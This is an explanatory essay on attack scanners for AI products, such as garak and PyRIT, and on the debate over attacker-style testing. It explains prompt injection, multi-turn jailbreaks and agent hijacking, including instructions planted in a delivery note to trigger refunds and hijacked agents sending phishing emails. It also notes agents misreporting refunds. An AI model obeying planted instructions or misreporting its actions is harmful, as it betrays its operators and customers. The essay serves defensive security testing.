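# Scanning AI products from an attacker's point of view: the case for it, its limits, and the dispute over releasing the tools

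## What an attack scanner for AI products is and how it works

An attack scanner for AI products is a program that sends many hostile inputs to a product built on an AI model and reports which ones made it fail. Most such products run on large language models, which respond to text with text. Some are chatbots, and others are agents, which can also call other software to act on the world. Security teams have run scanners against networks and websites for decades, but those scanners look for flaws in protocols and code, and a language model can fail without any such flaw. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) write in *garak* that an attacker needs only "a decent command of natural language". Their paper describes garak, a free scanner that the chipmaker NVIDIA now maintains.

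Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant. The assistant is a language model with a page of standing instructions from the shop (a system prompt) and two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. The instructions allow refunds only on the customer's own orders, and only within thirty days of delivery.

A scanner's target is the system it attacks, which can be a bare model, a chatbot, an agent or a whole application. A probe is a set of inputs, or a procedure for producing them, designed to cause one kind of failure. A detector is the part of the scanner that judges whether a reply counts as that failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a detector or a human judge counts as successful. An attack is static if the probe fixes its inputs in advance, and adaptive if the probe changes them in response to what the target does.

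The failures that matter most to the shop come from prompt injection, in which the model treats text as instructions against the application owner's wishes. A customer might type such text into the chat, or plant it in a delivery note that the assistant reads when it looks up the order. A jailbreak can use some of the same techniques, but it gets a model to produce what the model's developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as code for malware.

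None of this makes sense without a statement of what the product should and should not do. Derczynski and colleagues write that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". Profanity from the shop's assistant is a failure, but the owner of a tool that drafts dialogue for crime novels may want the same words. A scanner can find the behaviour, but somebody at the shop must first decide that it is unwelcome.

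### Attacking AI, attacking with AI, and benchmarking

People often call this practice "AI red teaming". Red teaming, a term computer security took from warfare, means testing by people or programs that act as an opponent. In AI, people now use the term for almost any search for harmful output. It is also easy to confuse with two related activities.

Scanning an AI product differs from using AI to attack other software because the target is different. A language model that hunts for flaws in the shop's web server and writes code to exploit them is attacking ordinary software, and the findings concern the server. A scanner that tries to talk the support assistant into a refund is attacking an AI system. Many tools for testing AI products also use a second language model to write the attacks, so the presence of an attacking model doesn't show which kind of attack it is.

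Scanning also differs from benchmarking. A benchmark gives every model the same questions so that their average scores can be compared. In a scan, a tester looks for ways one product fails, and may change the inputs from run to run to suit that product. Derczynski and colleagues call it "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, partly because the output ought to vary with context. They also argue that fixed sets of prompts become less useful over time, because developers train against the published prompts, scores rise, and the prompts represent less and less of what a real attacker would try. In garak's *FAQ*, the developers add that scores from different probes share no common scale, so 90 per cent on one and 70 per cent on another do not show which weakness is worse.

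In practice, the line between scanners and benchmarks is less clear than that argument suggests. According to garak's *Reporting* page, garak now also grades a target against a set of recently tested models by default, and such a relative grade is at least similar to a benchmark score. Their uses still differ, because a buyer choosing between two models wants the average, while the shop wants to know which messages get past its instructions. One reliable attack matters more to the shop than a good average.

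### One scan, part by part

The developers of garak modelled it on two older security tools. Nmap, which its author Fyodor presented in 1997, finds out what is running on a network by sending packets of data to machines and analysing what comes back. The Metasploit Framework is a shared library of exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of a known weakness. When someone finds a new weakness, contributors add an exploit for it, which testers can then run against their own systems. Garak sends inputs and studies the responses, as Nmap does, and has a shared collection of attacks like Metasploit's, to which anyone can add an attack as a small piece of Python code.

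A scan starts with the generator, garak's name for the connection to the target. The generator can be anything that returns text when given text: a model on the tester's own machine, a commercial model reached over the internet, or a finished application. Despite its name, it does not generate the attacks. For the shop's assistant, the tester would use the general web connector and write a short configuration file with the assistant's address and message format. Derczynski and colleagues note that the target need not contain a language model, although the tool works best when there is one somewhere in the system.

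Each probe tests for a single kind of weakness, and a run can send thousands of prompts. Some of garak's probes attempt prompt injection or well-known jailbreaks. One group checks whether the model will repeat passages from its training data. Another checks whether it recommends software packages that do not exist, because a criminal can register the invented name and fill the package with malware. According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, whoever writes a probe declares its goal, its place in standard lists of weaknesses and the detector that should evaluate its results.

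Buffs are optional steps that turn a probe's prompts into variants before they reach the target, such as lower-case, paraphrased or encoded versions, or ones translated into a second language and back. The idea comes from fuzzing, the old practice of feeding a program distorted input to see whether it breaks. A filter that stops one wording may let the same request through in another form. Garak also tests encodings with a separate probe. Newer models are not always safer against encoded prompts. In a sample comparison, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* reports that ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded injections than an older GPT-3 variant, which was susceptible to only two encodings. A likely reason is that a model has to be able to decode an instruction before it can follow it.

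The target's replies then go to the detectors. The simplest detectors search for words or phrases whose presence or absence signals failure. One checks for invented software packages by looking up each name in the public package index. Others are classifiers, small models trained to recognise toxic or misleading text. Each detector returns a score for each reply. According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, garak's evaluator by default counts a score of 0.5 or more as a "hit", meaning the attack succeeded. Detectors miss some failures and flag some acceptable replies, so a person needs to read each hit before anyone treats it as a finding.

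A harness coordinates these parts. The default harness, according to garak's reference documentation, takes the probes one at a time and applies to each the detectors that the probe's author recommended. An alternative, described in garak's *Managing it*, runs every chosen detector on every chosen probe. This takes longer but may catch a failure that the probe's author did not have in mind.

At the end of a run, garak writes three files. A log records every prompt, reply and score, so that an auditor can reconstruct the run. A "hit log" holds only the successful attacks. A summary page groups results by probe or by a public list of weaknesses, such as the Top 10 for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security non-profit.

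### A single probe against the shop's assistant

Suppose a static probe for prompt injection holds 20 prompts. Each is written to make the assistant ignore the shop's instructions and print a harmless phrase that the tester chose beforehand. If the assistant prints the phrase, a customer's text has overridden the shop's instructions.

The tester points the generator at a staging copy of the assistant, with dummy orders and no connection to the payment system, because the scanner carries out real attacks and an assistant with a working refund tool could send out real money. The harness sends each of the 20 prompts ten times, which is garak's default. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one reply to a prompt is poor evidence of what the next will be. The detector searches each of the 200 replies for the marker phrase and finds it in 14.

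The report line for this probe gives its name, the detector's name, the verdict FAIL, and the count of replies that passed, 186 of 200, which means an attack success rate of 7 per cent. A single hit is enough for a FAIL. When there are at least 30 replies, current versions of garak add a confidence interval, here roughly 3.5 to 10.5 per cent, to allow for chance variation.

Seven per cent sounds mild, but an attacker can try again and needs to succeed only once. The report therefore gives a second figure, which garak calls hit@k: the chance that at least one of *k* attempts with the same prompt gets through, averaged over all prompts. The method comes from an earlier measure for code-writing models. If a prompt received *n* replies and *c* of them were hits, the estimate for that prompt is

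1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* replies out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that a random pick of *k* replies contains no hit at all. For a prompt that worked once in ten tries, the estimate is 10 per cent for one attempt, 50 per cent for five and 100 per cent for ten. Now suppose that the 14 hits against the shop's assistant came from 8 of the 20 prompts. Then hit@1 is 7 per cent and hit@10 is 40 per cent, from the very same replies. Anyone who quotes a success rate for an AI product without the number of attempts behind it has left out half of the result.

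The shop learns that text from a customer can sometimes override its instructions. It does not yet know whether anyone can get a refund that way. The model might print a silly phrase on request and still follow the refund rules, or the refund tool might check the customer's identity itself, in which case the worst outcome is an embarrassing screenshot. Derczynski and colleagues claim only that their tool measures how easily a tester can draw certain behaviour out of a model. They leave faults in the surrounding system, such as weak access controls, to other tools.

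### What has changed since the 2024 paper

The current release of garak appears to be version 0.17.0, from September 2026, according to *Garak*, an assessment of the tool by the consultancy Rubinlake. The tool's parts and their names are the same as in 2024, but what it attacks and how it counts have changed.

Even the first design was partly adaptive. Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small and by then very old language model, on conversational turns that had previously led other models into toxic replies, then had it hold five-exchange conversations with seven target models. A classifier found toxic replies from all seven, at rates from 1.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 per cent for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. The results show that a weak attacker can succeed if it reacts to the replies, though the figures have no bearing on the models of 2026.

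Version 0.15.0, released in May 2026, applied the same idea to agents. Its "agent breaker" probe, described in garak's reference pages, starts with a list of the agent's tools or requests one from the agent. A separate attacking model then analyzes each tool for ways to abuse it and writes an attack. If the attack fails, the model uses all the earlier attempts to write a better one, up to a default limit of five attempts per tool. The probe stops as soon as one succeeds. Against the shop's assistant, it would soon target the refund tool and try to get a refund on somebody else's order, which is much closer to the shop's real worry than a marker phrase.

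The probe is off by default, so a team that runs garak on an agent with its default settings has not tested the agent's tools. The probe also checks for success in the conversation with the agent. An assistant may claim to have issued a refund that it never made, or issue one without mentioning it, so the shop's payment records are more reliable evidence.

A second change is garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, which separates an attack's technique, such as role-play, from its intent, the behaviour that the attacker wants. Testers can then try one technique on many behaviours, or many techniques on one behaviour, and read the results in a grid. CAS also addresses the question of policy from the 2024 paper. Before crediting an attack with a result, testers need to know what the target does when asked plainly. If the shop's assistant reads out other customers' addresses on a simple request,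 then obtaining one with a clever prompt doesn't show that the prompt's cleverness mattered, and the shop has a worse problem than prompt injection. The developers described CAS as "experimental and incomplete as of July 2026".

### PyRIT and the attacking conversation

Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) typically attacks through a conversation with an objective, while garak's basic unit is a prompt. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, lists PyRIT's main parts as orchestrators, targets, converters, scorers and memory. Converters roughly correspond to garak's buffs, and scorers to its detectors. The orchestrator, which runs the conversation, has no close counterpart in a static scan.

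In the shop's case, the tester would first write down the objective in ordinary words: obtain a refund on another customer's order. The orchestrator passes the objective to an attacking model, which writes an opening message to the assistant. A scorer, often a third language model, judges whether the assistant's answer meets the objective. If it does, the loop ends and the tester has a transcript of a successful attack. If not, the orchestrator returns the answer to the attacking model, which uses it to write the next message. The loop repeats until the attack works or the conversation reaches its turn limit.

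This differs even from garak's agent probe, which opens a new conversation for every attempt. In one continuing conversation, an attacker can start with an innocent question about delivery times, establish a false identity over several messages and then ask for the refund. An assistant that would refuse the request as a first message may grant it at the eighth, and testing with single prompts would miss that weakness.

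The success rate also has a different denominator in each design, so a rate of 20 per cent means something different in each. In a static scan the denominator is the number of replies, while in a conversational test it is usually the number of attacks, each of which may contain many exchanges. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, from the documentation of another kit for attacking agents, shows a report with one row per attack, giving the number of turns, a judge's score from 0 to 1 and a verdict of breach, defended or error. One of the kit's strategies withdraws any message that the agent refused and tries another, so many refusals can precede a breach.

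A static scan is useful for trying many attacks and repeating the same test. The shop can send the same thousands of prompts before launch and again after each change to the model or its instructions, then compare the two logs. Its weakness is that the prompts are old. Developers have widely trained their models against the famous jailbreaks, and Rubinlake warns that passing them overstates a product's resistance to new attacks. The conversational loop is useful for testing in depth when a team already knows which outcome it fears. It costs more per finding because two or three models have to run at once. Its results also depend on the attacking model's skill, so a failed attack may mean either that the assistant is sound or that the attacker is weak.

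Microsoft's own use of PyRIT suggests that the loop helps human testers more than it replaces them. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that the company's AI Red Team had used the tool in over 100 operations by October 2024, including tests of its Copilot assistants. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a shift from fully manual probing to "red teaming supported by automation". It explains that when a model's answers vary, only repeated testing can estimate how likely a failure is. This reason for automation applies equally to garak.

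PyRIT and garak differ in emphasis, and the difference is shrinking. PyRIT can also send single prompts in bulk, and according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, its version 1.0.0 adopted some of garak's attack techniques. Garak now has an attacking model that learns from its failures.

### A short chronology

Network scanners date from the 1990s. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, who had urged administrators in 1993 to examine their own sites as an intruder would, released the scanner SATAN in 1995, which caused considerable controversy. Nmap followed in 1997. In the later 2010s researchers published libraries for attacking image classifiers, programs that label pictures. AI red teams still use one of these, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Garak, a scanner for language models, appeared in 2023; the sample run in its *Reading the results* is dated 24 July of that year. Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT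 on 22 February 2024, and the papers on both tools appeared later that year. Developers then turned to agents. In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) extended its AI Red Teaming Agent, a commercial service built on PyRIT, from models to agents. Garak added its agent probe in May 2026, and in June the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a hands-on assessment of PyRIT for testing agents. PyRIT reached version 1.0.0 on 24 July 2026.

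## The case for looking at an AI product as an attacker would

The argument for testing a system by attacking it is older than language models. Farmer and Venema made it to Unix administrators on the early internet in their 1993 paper *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*. They thought many administrators knew only the most trivial attacks and so could not judge how much protection their sites needed. They proposed to "look through the eyes of a potential intruder" and show why a weakness matters, instead of merely saying that it does.

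Their worked example is an imaginary company whose administrator uses a borrowed account on an outside machine to examine her own network. One service lets anyone look up which accounts exist and where each account's files are stored. Another lists the directories that the machine shares with other machines. Both services work as designed, so an inspector who checked only whether each one worked correctly would have passed them. Together, however, they reveal that the guest account's files are in a directory that anyone on the internet can open and alter, where an intruder can leave a file that lets him log in without a password.

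AI agents can fail in the same way. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested agents against hijacking, a kind of prompt injection in which the attacker plants instructions in an email, file or website that the agent will read. One task in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* was to make an agent find everyone its user was meeting that day and send each of them a phishing email with their name in it. The calendar and the email program both work as intended. CAISI attributes the problem to agents combining the developer's trusted instructions and outside data in a single input. The online shop's support assistant has the same weakness. Its lookup tool correctly returns a delivery note and its refund tool correctly pays when the assistant calls it, but a customer who writes instructions into the note may be able to make the assistant issue a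 refund.

Farmer and Venema wanted people to make informed decisions about how to secure a site, "or not", and they thought that "knowing why something is a problem" was the key to such decisions. They did not expect administrators to close every hole, and remarked that if security were all that mattered, nobody would ever turn a computer on. They also chose not to just list bugs, because there would always be new ones.

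### What language models add to the argument

A language model accepts more inputs than anyone could try. If a message has twenty words and its writer has ten choices for each, there are 10²⁰ possible messages, and a tester who sent a million a second would need about three million years to send them all. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* refers to an "enormous space of possible natural language attacks". An ordinary program also accepts too many inputs to try, but its code sorts them into cases that a tester can read and try one by one, whereas a language model has no such list. Derczynski and colleagues call the weaknesses of language models an open class, which nobody can list in full even for a single model. Testers can therefore try only a tiny fraction of the possible attacks and need some way to choose which. One way to choose is to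 consider what attackers would want and how they might try to get it.

Testers also have no complete specification to test against. A payroll program can be checked against the tax tables, but the shop's assistant has only a page of instructions, and customers will ask about many things the page does not mention. Nobody could write down the correct reply to every message. A tester who plays the attacker does not need a complete specification, because he only has to recognise a bad outcome, such as a refund paid to the wrong person.

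Derczynski and colleagues point out that developers update models that are already in use, sometimes from one day to the next. A careful review of the assistant's design can therefore go out of date even if the shop changes nothing. An attack that worked last month may also fail on the updated model, so a tester has to keep finding new ones.

The range of possible attackers is also unusually wide. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had been attacking language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The interviewees included machine-learning engineers and a professional penetration tester, but also an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Inie and colleagues contrast this with earlier targets, where getting round the manufacturer's controls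 on a phone took specialised knowledge, and the tricks anyone could manage, such as disguising words to beat a spam filter, did little damage. They also cite a study with 92 participants in which people with no computing background jailbroke models effectively, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better.

The interviewers sought out the most active people in online discussions, and none of those they describe meant harm. The interviews therefore show how far the skill had spread beyond security work, but they provide little evidence of how many criminals have it. Models have also become more robust to known static attacks since then. But in the competition that CAISI helped to analyse, over 400 participants found at least one successful attack against each of 13 leading models.

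The last reason is that a demonstration can persuade a product's owner when a warning does not. An owner can dispute a theoretical weakness for months, but a transcript in which the assistant refunds a stranger's order shows that it can happen, leaving only the questions of how often and at what cost. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* states that "if we get a failure just one time, then the failure is possible", and the company postpones a model's release when the model falls short in such tests. Even Farmer and Venema, who were experts, reported that writing their paper taught them little about how to break in, but that they learned how well the methods worked by trying them on their own machines and those of friendly sites. Neither work set out to measure whether demonstrations move people more than warnings do, so that claim is still a practitioner's observation.

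### Rare failures and repeated attempts

An average over test messages describes how a product treats a message picked at random, but an attacker picks messages for their effect and needs only one that works. The average can also combine very different outcomes. CAISI reports a mean success rate of 57 per cent over five hijacking tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The ransom task would deserve attention even if its success rate were low.

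Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 300, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the attacker has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through. His chance reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts. The hit@k figure in a garak report estimates the same kind of chance, but only for as many attempts as the tester recorded for each prompt, whereas the formula can project it for more.

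Suppose the shop now makes its assistant ten times safer, cutting *p* to 0.1 per cent. The attacker's chance over 300 attempts drops to 26 per cent, but he can restore it to 95 per cent by making about 3,000. The value of the improvement therefore depends on what each attempt costs him. CAISI likewise limits its argument for repeated testing to cases where an attacker can try many times without significant cost. If the shop suspends an account after five suspicious messages, an attacker with one account and a 1 per cent chance of success per message has less than a 5 per cent chance in total.

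Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that a model that refuses a harmful request once may answer it when asked again. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none succeeded. They then sent each one 100 times in the same words, at an ordinary randomness setting. A second language model, used as a judge, found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A search for phrases of refusal counted all 50 as successful, though some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training had made unsafe answers from this model unlikely but not impossible.

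The gap between the two judges points to a problem with the formula, which also applies to the detector's mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe replies and its errors are independent, it has a 95 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 300 safe replies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want testers to validate the whole procedure, including the step that selects one reply out of many.

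Real attempts are often correlated, so the formula overstates the attacker's chance of success. In the extreme case, a product always gives the same reply to the same message, so 300 attempts are equivalent to one and the chance stays at 1 per cent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of attacks that make many tries and keep the first success, describes an experiment that came close to this. A template turned each request into a single fixed text and the target's settings removed its randomness, so a hundred attempts differed only through accidents in how the server processed them. The study recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts.

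Attempts are also linked when some requests are harder than others. Imagine 100 forbidden requests with an average success rate of 1 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, an attacker who makes 300 attempts at every request will succeed with about 95 of them. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, he will succeed with exactly one, however long he goes on. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the range in between. They give each request its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After many attempts, the share of requests that have succeeded is then close to

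1 − *C* / *n*^α,

where *C* and α depend on how the chances are spread. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, so the curve climbs slowly. Take an average of 1 per cent again, with α at 0.4, a value from one of their simulations. After 300 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded with about 58 per cent of them in this model, and getting to 95 per cent takes roughly 70,000 attempts at each.

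This should reassure the shop only if the attacker insists on one particular request. If any of the hundred outcomes would satisfy him, he can choose the easiest, and the difficulty of the other 99 doesn't protect the shop. Feng and colleagues also found that which of two attack methods works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, the method that did worse on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. When CAISI repeated its five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every task had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success on each attempt, at least one success on each task would have been practically certain, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

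An attacker who learns creates the opposite error, because assuming a constant chance of success then underestimates the risk. His chance rises with each attempt, so the formula has to multiply a different failure probability for each one. Suppose he starts at 1 per cent and gains one percentage point with every failure. His probability of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is about 90 per cent, against 18 per cent for an attacker who learns nothing.

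CAISI saw a large effect of this kind with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted previously tested attacks much better than the version before it. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the upgraded model on some of the tasks in a simulated workplace, then tried them on the rest. The best existing attack had succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The model dates from October 2024, so the percentages do not describe current products, but the gap suggests that a product's resistance to old attacks is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

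### Exploring instead of benchmarking

Derczynski and colleagues conclude that security testing should be exploratory, because a tester facing a new product seldom knows which breaches to look for or how to cause them. Anyone who knew both could build a benchmark fairly easily. In support, they cite the British Ministry of Defence's handbook on red teaming, whose list of purposes includes challenging assumptions and widening the search for information, and they note that most of the purposes listed concern discovery. They see the tester's job as finding out which attack strategies make a particular model fail, and in which ways.

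NVIDIA adds that although low marks on a security benchmark reveal weaknesses, full marks do not show that a model is secure, since its developers may have prepared it for the published prompts. Microsoft objects to relying on benchmarks for a different reason, which is that red teaming probes whole systems and not only the models inside them. A model's benchmark score will not cover the shop's refund tool, for example.

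These are good arguments against trusting a benchmark, but they also count against a static scan, which is also a set of prompts written in advance. NVIDIA itself describes red teaming as manual work. A person senses that the model is close to complying and varies the request slightly, or sees a refusal coming and starts a new conversation. On this view, the automated parts are mostly useful for giving that person ideas. Inie and colleagues also include "manual" in their definition. A team that runs garak's fixed probes and files the report is doing something closer to benchmarking than to what the tool's developers recommend. Exploration begins when someone reads the successful attacks and follows them up, or when an adaptive probe does part of that work.

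Garak's developers have meanwhile given users more of the scores that the paper warned about. One score grades the target against recent models. As garak's *Calibration* explains, it is a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the target's pass rate on a test is above or below those models' average. A target can fail most of the attacks and still have an excellent Z-score if the other models failed even more. Garak also gives a single overall figure for the risk from a target, which its *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes as "rough".

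Benchmarks can help a buyer see how models differ in security. CAISI found that the models in the competition differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded against them, and that more capable models were not always safer. The claim by Derczynski and colleagues that benchmarks are not a productive way to evaluate security is therefore too sweeping, but it is still true that a good score cannot replace a search for new failures.

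### Where the policy comes from

Scanning an AI product requires some idea of what counts as a failure. Derczynski and colleagues hold that there is no failure without a policy. They base this on a definition in which an attack arises from a conflict between the application's builder, its user and the output of outside tools. If nobody knows what the builder wants, an attack has nothing to override. They write that vile text from a model with no policy may be "bad form", but is not a security issue.

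Yet they also say that a garak audit gives decision makers a stronger foundation for writing a policy. Nothing an audit finds before the policy exists can count as a failure, but the audit can still show how the product behaves. A scan might establish that the shop's assistant will promise a discount to anyone who claims to be a journalist. The shop had no rule about that, and now it can make one. But the scan detected the promise only because whoever wrote the detector had guessed that an owner might object to it. A scanner reflects its developers' rough idea of a policy, and it will miss whatever they did not think of.

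In their Context-Aware Scanning, the developers of garak have since used "policy" in a second sense, to mean what the target does when asked plainly. They distinguish this "observed policy" from one the owner may write, which marks each kind of behaviour as allowed, forbidden or undecided. Software can list the differences between the two, but only the owner can decide which are faults.

The original claim is wrong if "policy" means a written document. NVIDIA counts the breach of a "behavior contract" as a failure whether the contract is explicit or implicit, and Inie and colleagues describe the first attackers of ChatGPT as breaking both explicit and implicit norms. A shop that gives away a customer's address has failed that customer even if it never wrote a rule about addresses. NVIDIA also separates tests of content from tests of security, which concern the confidentiality, integrity and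 availability of a system. The shop took on a duty to protect these when it began to keep customer records, before it had a chatbot. The claim fits content such as profanity better, because there the owner's wishes decide what counts as a fault.

So the attacker's view requires at least some idea of what there is to lose. Farmer and Venema assumed this when they wrote that the right level of protection depends on what has to be protected. The attacker's view then makes that idea more specific. The shop may start out knowing only that it doesn't want to give money away. After seeing a planted delivery note trigger a refund, it can write a rule that the refund tool must check whose order it is paying for, whatever the assistant has been told. Other rules can't be found this way. For example, imagining what a thief would do won't help the shop decide how the assistant should treat a bereaved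 customer who asks for a refund on the thirty-first day.

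## The case for starting from the design or from the people harmed

Some security engineers think a team should begin by examining its product's design, because it learns more from that than from attacking the product. Other critics would begin with the people the product might harm, since an AI product can harm someone without being attacked. These positions often appear together, but they recommend different work, and a good argument against one may not work against the other.

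### What engineers already know

Adam Shostack, a security engineer who worked at Microsoft, argues in *Think Like An Attacker?* that the advice in his title is useless to most people because they have no idea what matters to an attacker or how one approaches a problem. He compares it to telling someone to think like a professional chef when they have never planned a menu or cooked a hundred dinners in an hour. Engineers know the design of their own software, so he would have them use it to build a threat model, a structured account of what a system must protect, what can go wrong and what its makers will do about it.

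Shostack adds in *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* that people who try to think like an attacker may get it wrong. He cites President Obama's admission that American analysts underestimated the tribal divisions in Libya. If a huge intelligence service can misread a whole society, he asks, why should a developer expect to understand how a foreign hacking unit thinks? He also recalls a Microsoft developer who told him he had no idea how attackers thought and no time to read a book about it. Shostack still wants engineers to pay attention to what real attackers do, but he doesn't think they need to imagine being one.

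For the online shop, an engineer could draw a diagram of the customer, the support assistant, its two tools and the payment system, then ask what could go wrong at each connection. At the refund tool, she might notice that it accepts any order number the assistant sends and that nothing checks whose order it is. She would have found the shop's most expensive weakness without writing a hostile message. The static probe that made the assistant print a marker phrase did not show whether anyone could get a refund.

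The best reply comes from John Kelsey, a former consultant, in a comment under Shostack's post. He writes that designers usually like their systems, so they spend their time thinking of reasons an attack would fail. Kelsey often found major problems just by asking a designer what would stop him from doing this or that. The designer often had all the information needed to find the flaw but had never looked for it. This is a good reason to ask an attacker's questions, and the shop's engineer needed one of them when she reached the refund tool. But it also supports Shostack's view that the necessary knowledge is in the design. Kelsey admits that he doesn't know how to teach the attacker's mindset and suspects it is partly a talent, so telling a whole workforce to adopt it is poor advice.

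Language models weaken both halves of Shostack's comparison. Interviews by Inie and colleagues showed that attacking a model takes little special knowledge, and a scanner supplies known techniques to developers who could not have invented them. The engineers also know less about their own product, because the shop rents its model from a company that does not explain how it was trained. Shostack's advice works well for the tools and connections around the model, but much less well for the model itself.

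### Penetrate and patch

In 2005 Marcus Ranum, who invented an early type of firewall, published an essay on the six dumbest ideas in computer security. The third was "penetrate and patch", which means attacking a system, fixing whatever the attack exposed and attacking it again. Coding Horror's summary of the essay, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, states his objection as the principle that security starts from the inside. Another was "enumerating badness", or relying on a list of known threats to protect a system.

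Both habits are common in AI security. A developer collects successful jailbreaks, trains the model to refuse them or adds them to a filter, and releases the result. The model then resists those attacks. When CAISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new attacks succeeded far more often than the old ones, as one would expect from Ranum's argument.

An early reply, from the consultant Matthew Hackling (2005) on a security mailing list, was about money. He had been amazed when a manufacturing client told him it could cope with losing its computer network to a worm for up to three days. Occasional losses cost the client less than preventing them. Hackling concluded that a company's security spending depends on how much risk it is willing to take. His argument is fair for a factory that pays for its own downtime, but it works less well for the shop, whose customers would suffer much of the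 harm if the assistant gave away their addresses.

A stronger reply is that a patch can prevent much more than the attack that led to it. If the shop responds to a planted delivery note by blocking the tester's wording, Ranum is right, because the next tester will use different words. But if the shop makes the refund tool check who owns the order, a single attack has led to a better design. Ranum is therefore right to object to a common way of responding to findings, but that is no reason to stop looking for them.

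### The badness-ometer

Gary McGraw, a specialist in software security, makes a more precise objection in *Beyond the Badness-ometer* (2006). He explains that penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system, work well on networks because people know how a network should be set up. A firewall should block certain ports, for example, and a tester can check whether it does. Applications vary much more. McGraw calls a set of ready-made attacks on an application a "badness-ometer", with a scale from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows", because a successful attack shows that the application is in bad shape, but if all the attacks fail, its owner knows only that it survived them.

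McGraw nevertheless hoped that everyone would buy such a tool, because the shock might persuade companies to build security in from the start. In *Software Security*, a post on Princeton's CITP blog, he says these tools have "a modicum of value", mostly for organisations new to the subject.

Nash (2006), replying on a mailing list, agreed that testers can never try every attack but argued that skilled ones still cover the attacks that matter, because they keep up with attackers' methods. McGraw replied that he mostly agreed. He had ranked penetration testing third among the practices in his latest book, since bad decisions about software in use can undo any amount of careful review beforehand, but he still thought it a bad way to start. *Is Penetration Testing a Good Idea?* (McGraw, 2005) had recommended first giving testers a complete risk analysis so that they could aim at the weakest parts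 of a system. By that standard, a team that runs a scanner's default probes before anyone has diagrammed the system is working in the wrong order.

Another reply is statistical. If a scanner makes 3,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, the formula for repeated attempts lets the tester be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below roughly 0.1 per cent, or about 3 divided by the number of attempts. That is more informative than "Who Knows", but it applies only to attempts of the kind the scanner made, and a thief may try something else. The shop can use the figure to compare this month's assistant with last month's, but McGraw is right that it does not prove the assistant is secure.

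### "No Security Meter for AI"

McGraw later co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group on the security of AI. Its *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), published in May, extends his old argument to language models. The institute first criticizes benchmarks. Like Derczynski and colleagues, it holds that publishing a benchmark spoils it, and it adds that benchmarks tend to measure narrow performance anyway. It cites researchers at Berkeley who got near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. Security is even harder to score because it is an emergent property, which depends on how all the parts of a system work together. The institute also warns that a model that does well on security tasks is not necessarily secure itself.

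*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which came out of a workshop the month before, is similarly critical of benchmarks for agents that do security work. It identifies three classes of weakness and concludes that "the benchmarks themselves are not yet secure".

These are good reasons to distrust high scores, but they matter less for an individual successful attack. If a transcript and the payment records show that the assistant refunded a stranger's order, the shop has a problem even if the benchmark was bad.

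The institute criticises attack testing more directly when it compares AI security with software security in 1998. In 1998, it says, the software industry concentrated on penetration tests and on buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than will fit and an attacker uses the excess to take control. In 2026 most security people are talking about AI red teaming and prompt injection. In the years between, software companies learned to read their code for weaknesses and to analyse the risks in a system's architecture. Standards for the process of building software came next, such as the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which records the security practices that companies actually follow. The institute thinks AI security is at the same early stage, and that a similar way of measuring it will "probably" work.

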